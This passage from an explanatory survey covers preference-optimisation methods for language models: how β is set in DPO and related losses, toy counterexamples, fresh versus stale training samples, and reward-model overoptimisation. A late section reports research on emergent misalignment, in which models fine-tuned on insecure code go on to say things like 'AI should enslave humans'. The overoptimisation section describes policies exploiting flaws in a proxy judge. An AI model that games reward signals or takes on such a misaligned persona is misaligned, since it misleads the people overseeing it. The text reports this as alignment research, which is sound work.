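Part of the difference between columns arises because DPO and IPO scale β differently. The Taylor expansion predicts that DPO at β behaves like IPO at β/4 near the reference. In the table, DPO's best β is between 2 and 10 times IPO's, with a geometric mean of about 5.6, which is reasonable agreement for such a coarse set of β values.

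SimPO's β values are larger than DPO's because SimPO divides by response length. For a 300-token response, a SimPO β of 1 corresponds to about 0.0033 on DPO's scale, close to DPO's best value for the 8B model. A SimPO β of 20 corresponds to about 0.067, close to DPO's best values for mathematics. Some software also uses "beta" for ORPO's weight on the whole preference term, rather than for a multiplier inside the logistic function.

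The effect of β also depends on the learning rate. With Adam, the margin at first grows at a speed set mainly by the learning rate, and the push to widen it fades once β × margin is large. The loss curve therefore depends roughly on β times the learning rate. The distance the policy has moved is the margin itself, which at a given loss is larger when β is smaller. This is why Kruzhilov's two runs had almost the same loss curves but different KL divergences. β times the learning rate was equal in both runs, while the ratio of learning rate to β differed fourfold.

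Gorbatovski and colleagues plotted quality against this ratio and found similar curves for the 3B and 8B Llama models. The ratio also helps to reconcile two of the sweeps, because Dutulescu and colleagues found a best DPO β about seven times that of the 8B Llama model, but at ten times the learning rate. At DPO's best settings, however, the ratio was more than 50 times higher for the 8B chat model than for either mathematics model, so no single value suits every model. One possible reason is that few answers to a mathematics problem are correct, so moving far from the reference is riskier.

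The number of training steps matters because DPO's margin keeps growing on pairs whose labels all agree. One pass through the data in Gorbatovski and colleagues' chat experiments took about 480 steps. Liu and colleagues trained for up to 6,000 steps, with smaller batches, and found that the best values of β were larger. Huang and colleagues' summarisation results are consistent with this, since a β that worked for one pass did badly after four.

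β also measures distance from a particular reference. Liu and colleagues replaced the usual reference with stronger models and found that this helped only when the stronger model resembled the one in training. The quality of the supervised model seems to matter less once it has had a modest amount of training. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' experiments, about 10% of the supervised data was enough for every method to reach at least 95% of its full-data score.

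Even so, β = 0.1 has remained a common default for DPO. The open chat models Zephyr and Tulu 2 were trained with it in 2023, and in 2026 Dutulescu and colleagues still described values around 0.1 as usual. Their baselines follow the published recipe for Olmo 3, a fully open model family from 2025 trained partly with DPO. From that recipe they took one pass over the data, 128 pairs per step, and a learning rate that rises for the first tenth of training and then falls steadily.

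They also set β to 0.1 for IPO, explaining that the IPO paper gives no recipe for language models. Near the reference, this is like running DPO with β at 0.4, and it is between 2 and 100 times the best IPO values in the table. IPO finished slightly behind DPO in their comparison, but at that setting the result is little evidence about the loss.

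## What can small settings show about language-model alignment?

An experiment with three responses and known preferences can completely settle some questions about language-model alignment, but not those whose answers depend on a property that a table of scores has and a language model lacks.

### Four kinds of claim

A single counterexample, however small, refutes a general guarantee if it meets the guarantee's assumptions. For example, one pair with a unanimous label refutes the claim that a large β always keeps DPO's optimum near its reference, and no result from a language model can change that.

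In a small setting, researchers can also find the exact policy that minimises a loss, by deriving it with algebra and checking it with a short training run. The result carries over to a language model only if the model can represent that policy and training reaches it.

A small setting can support a claim about a mechanism by showing that certain conditions are enough to produce an effect. In the brevity example, one shared parameter was enough to make a response that appeared in no comparison the most likely one. Measurements on a language model are still needed to show that it meets those conditions and that nothing else outweighs their effect.

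Small settings can't establish how often or how strongly an effect occurs in real training, because their results depend on the experimenter's choices. In Azar and colleagues' experiment with 1,000 equally good responses, increasing the number of comparisons from 1,000 to 5,000 would reduce the number of responses expected to lose every comparison they appear in from about 230 to about 7.

### Assumptions that language models break

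| Assumption in the table | In a language model | Conclusion at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each response has its own score | All responses share parameters | Training makes the preferred response more likely |
| The data cover every response | Almost all possible responses are missing | The loss has only one minimum |
| A response is a single choice | The model writes one token at a time | One method learns faster than another |
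| The experimenter knows the preferences | People disagree and make mistakes | A policy nearer the optimum is a better policy |
| Training runs to convergence | Training stops after a few passes | The final policy is the optimum |

Sharing parameters can change the optimum as well as the route to it, as it did with Gopalan and colleagues' unequal dataset.

Even when the preferences are known, DPO's ranking can depend on how often each response appears in the comparisons. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of people. One type gives responses A, B and C rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other gives them 3, 9 and 4, so B has the highest average reward. Suppose A and B appear equally often in the comparisons. DPO ranks B first if C makes up 2% of the compared responses, but ranks A first if C makes up 4%, even with unlimited data.

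Which response DPO favours also depends on the assumed amount of noise in people's choices. Under uniform comparisons DPO favours the first response, but if people choose as though all reward gaps were half as large, it favours the second. A simulation with the right rewards but the wrong noise level can therefore be wrong about which response DPO favours.

### Does DPO favour responses missing from its data?

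Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, studied this question in a three-response example and in models with up to 34 billion parameters. In the example, the reference policy produces responses 1 and 2 half the time each and never produces response 3. The only comparison favours response 1 over response 2. If the trained policy gives these two responses probabilities a and b, the DPO loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β), so every policy with b = 0 minimises it. One such policy produces response 1 10% of the time and response 3 90% of the time. PPO can't produce this policy, because the KL penalty would be infinite.

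This is a sound counterexample to the claim that the two methods always have the same solutions, but it doesn't show that DPO training would reach the bad solution. If each response has its own score and the reference policy gives response 3 a probability of 0.01, gradient descent lowers that probability to 0.003 by the time the margin reaches 4. The contrast with PPO is also weaker when the reference policy can produce response 3, because a reward model trained on this one pair might score it too highly.

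Their next experiment used eight prompts, eight possible responses to each, and small neural networks as the policy and reward model. DPO raised the probability of one response that the preference data didn't cover from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some uncovered responses, but the KL penalty kept PPO from producing them often. Shared parameters probably caused DPO's error. When each response has its own independent score and the reference is uniform, plain gradient descent never makes an uncovered response more likely. It spreads the covered responses' scores apart without changing their sum, which can only increase the total of their exponentials and so reduce the probability left for uncovered responses.

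Xu and colleagues then trained Llama-2-7B on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. They treated the more helpful response as preferred when both were safe, and the safer one as preferred otherwise. Helpfulness in the table is relative to a published model.

| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
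| DPO after extra supervised training on safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Also dropping pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| Also dropping pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Four rounds of DPO on newly sampled responses | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |

DPO became safer as the gap between its data and the model's own responses narrowed, which fits the small experiments. But the table lists only outcomes, not how much probability went to responses missing from the data, and some of the steps that narrowed the gap had other effects. The extra supervised training also taught safe answers directly. Dropping pairs in which both responses were safe removed the labels about helpfulness, which would make the model safer and less helpful under almost any explanation.

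Training DPO on newly sampled responses worked for safety but failed on programming problems, even though the labels were nearly perfect because tests can check whether a program is correct. With five attempts per problem, the 34-billion-parameter supervised model solved 38.6% of the introductory problems in the APPS dataset. DPO on newly sampled programs reduced this to 34.2%, while PPO raised it to 44.4%. When none of the samples was correct, Xu and colleagues used a solution from the dataset, so this wasn't a pure test of new samples. On the harder CodeContests problems, ordinary DPO cut the success rate from 15.2% to zero, while PPO raised it to 22.4%.

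PPO's advantage also depended on engineering. A basic version solved only 18.0% of the introductory APPS problems, far fewer than DPO on new samples. One improvement was to let the reference model slowly follow the policy, which raised the score from 42.3% to 44.4% even though it loosens the penalty that protected PPO in the three-response example.

### When do fresh samples help?

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, studied when it helps to train on responses the current policy has just generated (on-policy sampling). They started with a problem in which each prompt is one of 100 tokens, each response is ten tokens long, and the reward is known exactly. They used two reward functions, one that peaks at responses the reference policy rarely produces and one that peaks near its most likely responses. Fresh samples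 sped up learning in both cases, but stale samples did much less harm in the second.

The team then trained language models with artificial rewards for length. When shorter was always better, fresher samples helped PPO shorten its answers faster. When the target was the dataset's average length, which the reference model already tended to produce, freshness made little difference. They also trained Pythia-1.4B on comparisons labelled by a reward model, and fresher samples again gave higher rewards with two algorithms. This result supports the general direction of the prediction but doesn't test its condition, because the experiment had no second reward whose best responses were already likely.

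Other results from the small experiments transferred less well. With ten-token responses, IPO beat supervised training on the best of several samples under both reward functions. With one-token responses, supervised training did better under the reward that peaked near the reference. Under DPO, the likelihood of preferred responses fell in Pythia-1.4B but rose in Mistral-7B. Tajwar and colleagues suggest that this is because Mistral had more capacity and learned from pairs whose responses differed more clearly, but the two runs also used different datasets and starting points, so the comparison can't separate these causes.

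In a later experiment, fresh samples were not always better. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, trained three models with DPO on either UltraFeedback's existing responses or each model's own. The same reward model labelled both sets. The table gives the change in length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score after one round.

| Model | Score before | Existing responses | Own responses |
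|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 24.6% | +3.1 | +9.5 |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1% | +12.7 | +5.6 |
| Phi-2 | 5.8% | +0.2 | −1.6 |

Good responses were presumably rarest under the two weaker models, so Tajwar and colleagues' rule would predict the largest benefit from fresh samples there. One likely reason the prediction failed is that UltraFeedback contains responses from much stronger models, so the existing data included better answers than Zephyr could write. After a first round on those answers, Zephyr gained 12.5 points from its own responses and only 3.0 from another round on the existing ones. The small problem had not accounted for the quality of the existing data. The experiment also collected new responses once per round rather than continuously, which may have reduced their benefit.

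### Using a reward model as the truth

Human labels cost too much for researchers to track a policy's true quality throughout training. In an intermediate design, researchers treat the scores of a large "gold" reward model as the truth. They use the gold model to label comparisons, train a smaller proxy reward model on those labels, and train the policy against the proxy. They then score the policy's responses with the gold model.

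Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, introduced this design with a 6-billion-parameter judge, 100,000 comparisons and proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They optimised against the proxy with PPO or by best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. For best-of-n, the gain in true reward followed

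d(a − bd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence

and a and b are fitted constants. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and then falls. They chose the formula using n up to 1,000 and then tested it at n = 60,000, which raised the KL divergence from about 6 to about 10.

People could not have supplied enough labels to map this curve for so many proxies. The design also gives a cleaner signal than public benchmarks. When Sun and colleagues at NVIDIA compared two sets of training prompts, their judge's scores clearly distinguished the resulting models, but MT-Bench scores were too noisy to do so.

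Gao and colleagues also tested a toy model in which the proxy reward is the true reward plus independent noise. If both are normally distributed with equal variance, true reward should rise half as much as proxy reward and never fall. In the experiments it did fall. The failed prediction was useful because it ruled out independent noise as the whole explanation. Gao and colleagues suspect that the proxies fail on responses unlike their training data.

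The design leaves out the difference between what labellers choose and what people want. If a response exploits a flaw in the judge, the experiment counts it as an improvement. The proxies and the judge may also make the same errors because they are similar models with similar training, which would make the proxies look more reliable than they would be with people.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, brought the design up to date with a 70-billion-parameter judge and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They asked how the best achievable true reward grows with the number of comparisons, M. In their toy model, the rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The gain over the reference is at most

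s√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the allowed KL divergence and p is the chance that a response is relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant, and the best of n normal draws exceeds the mean by at most s√(2 log n). More data therefore helps very slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%.

The measured gains fitted this shape well. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. But log M explained 99.0%, so the data rule out fast growth more convincingly than they confirm the square root. (The larger proxies favoured √(log M) more clearly.)

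The toy model could fit the results well and still have the wrong mechanism. In the toy model, gains come only from responses that appeared in the comparisons, whereas the experiment measured gains on new responses to new prompts. The constant p represents all the generalisation between them. Aouad and colleagues also used the judge's scores to choose how far to optimise, which a developer with only the proxy can't do. They selected or reweighted responses from the reference without training a policy, so the experiment can't show what happens when training leads to responses the reference would almost never produce.

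### Broad misbehaviour from narrow training

Training a language model on one kind of prompt can change its answers to unrelated prompts, which cannot happen in a table of independent scores. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code and no comment. On eight unrelated open-ended questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

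A control experiment used the same insecure code, but the user explicitly asked for it, for example for teaching. Both models learned to write insecure code, but only the one trained without such requests also misbehaved on unrelated topics. Learning to prefer certain outputs makes a model produce them more often on prompts like those in training, whereas a general disposition changes its behaviour in a recognisably similar way on prompts unlike any in training. Examining only the trained outputs can't distinguish the two.

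These experiments show that a model can fit its training data equally well in two cases with very different consequences. They used supervised fine-tuning, so they don't show how DPO or β affects such generalisation.

It is unclear how general the disposition is. Betley and colleagues found more misaligned answers when they asked for a code-like format, which is closer to the training data. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko fine-tuned one model on six harmful domains (*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, 2026). Among the resulting models that behaved harmfully, some described themselves as misaligned and others as aligned.

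One explanation is that training strengthens a harmful persona already present in the model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports an experiment that removed a persona direction from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning that trained few parameters. This reduced broad misalignment from 4.75% to 1.6%, compared with 4.4% when a random direction was removed, and the model still learned the coding task. But in another run, which trained all the parameters while steering away from the persona, misalignment rose from about 24% to 51%. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists two rival explanations, the intent implied by the data and properties of the training process, and describes the question as open.

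Emergent misalignment is also easy to mismeasure. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost at once, but this was largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. Stopping training early usually avoided it while keeping over 90% of task performance.

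Betley and colleagues doubted that early stopping would work, because in their runs the coding skill kept improving after misalignment appeared. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried other learning schedules and found no strong run that was better aligned at an equal or lower training loss. These results are compatible if early stopping works by ending training before the model fully fits the data.

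### A test for transfer

To test whether a result from a small setting transfers, researchers should write down their prediction before training the language model. The prediction should include the condition under which the effect would disappear, because many explanations predict an effect in the same direction. Researchers should also fix the judge and any threshold, since *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* notes that misalignment rates for identical outputs shift substantially when either changes.

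The comparison then has to match how far each policy has moved from the reference policy, for which KL divergence is the natural measure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) compared DPO, IPO and SLiC across a range of KL divergences and found overoptimisation with all three, even though IPO's finite target appears to protect against it. Matching KL divergence is not enough when the optimisers differ, because Gao and colleagues found that PPO needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same proxy reward. It is therefore safer to compare methods at equal KL divergence and again at equal proxy reward.

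Each method also needs a β sweep like the one Gorbatovski and colleagues ran, with several checkpoints from each run, so that training for too long isn't mistaken for a failure of the method.

Researchers could test Xu and colleagues' hypothesis by predicting that DPO produces more responses unlike its dataset than PPO does at the same KL divergence from the reference model, and that adding labelled examples of those responses closes the gap. They would choose the similarity measure beforehand, vary β a hundredfold and save checkpoints over several passes through the data. If the two methods produced such responses equally often at equal KL divergence, DPO's apparent weakness would come from how far it had moved from the reference model. If a gap remained and the added examples didn't close it, missing data would be the wrong explanation.
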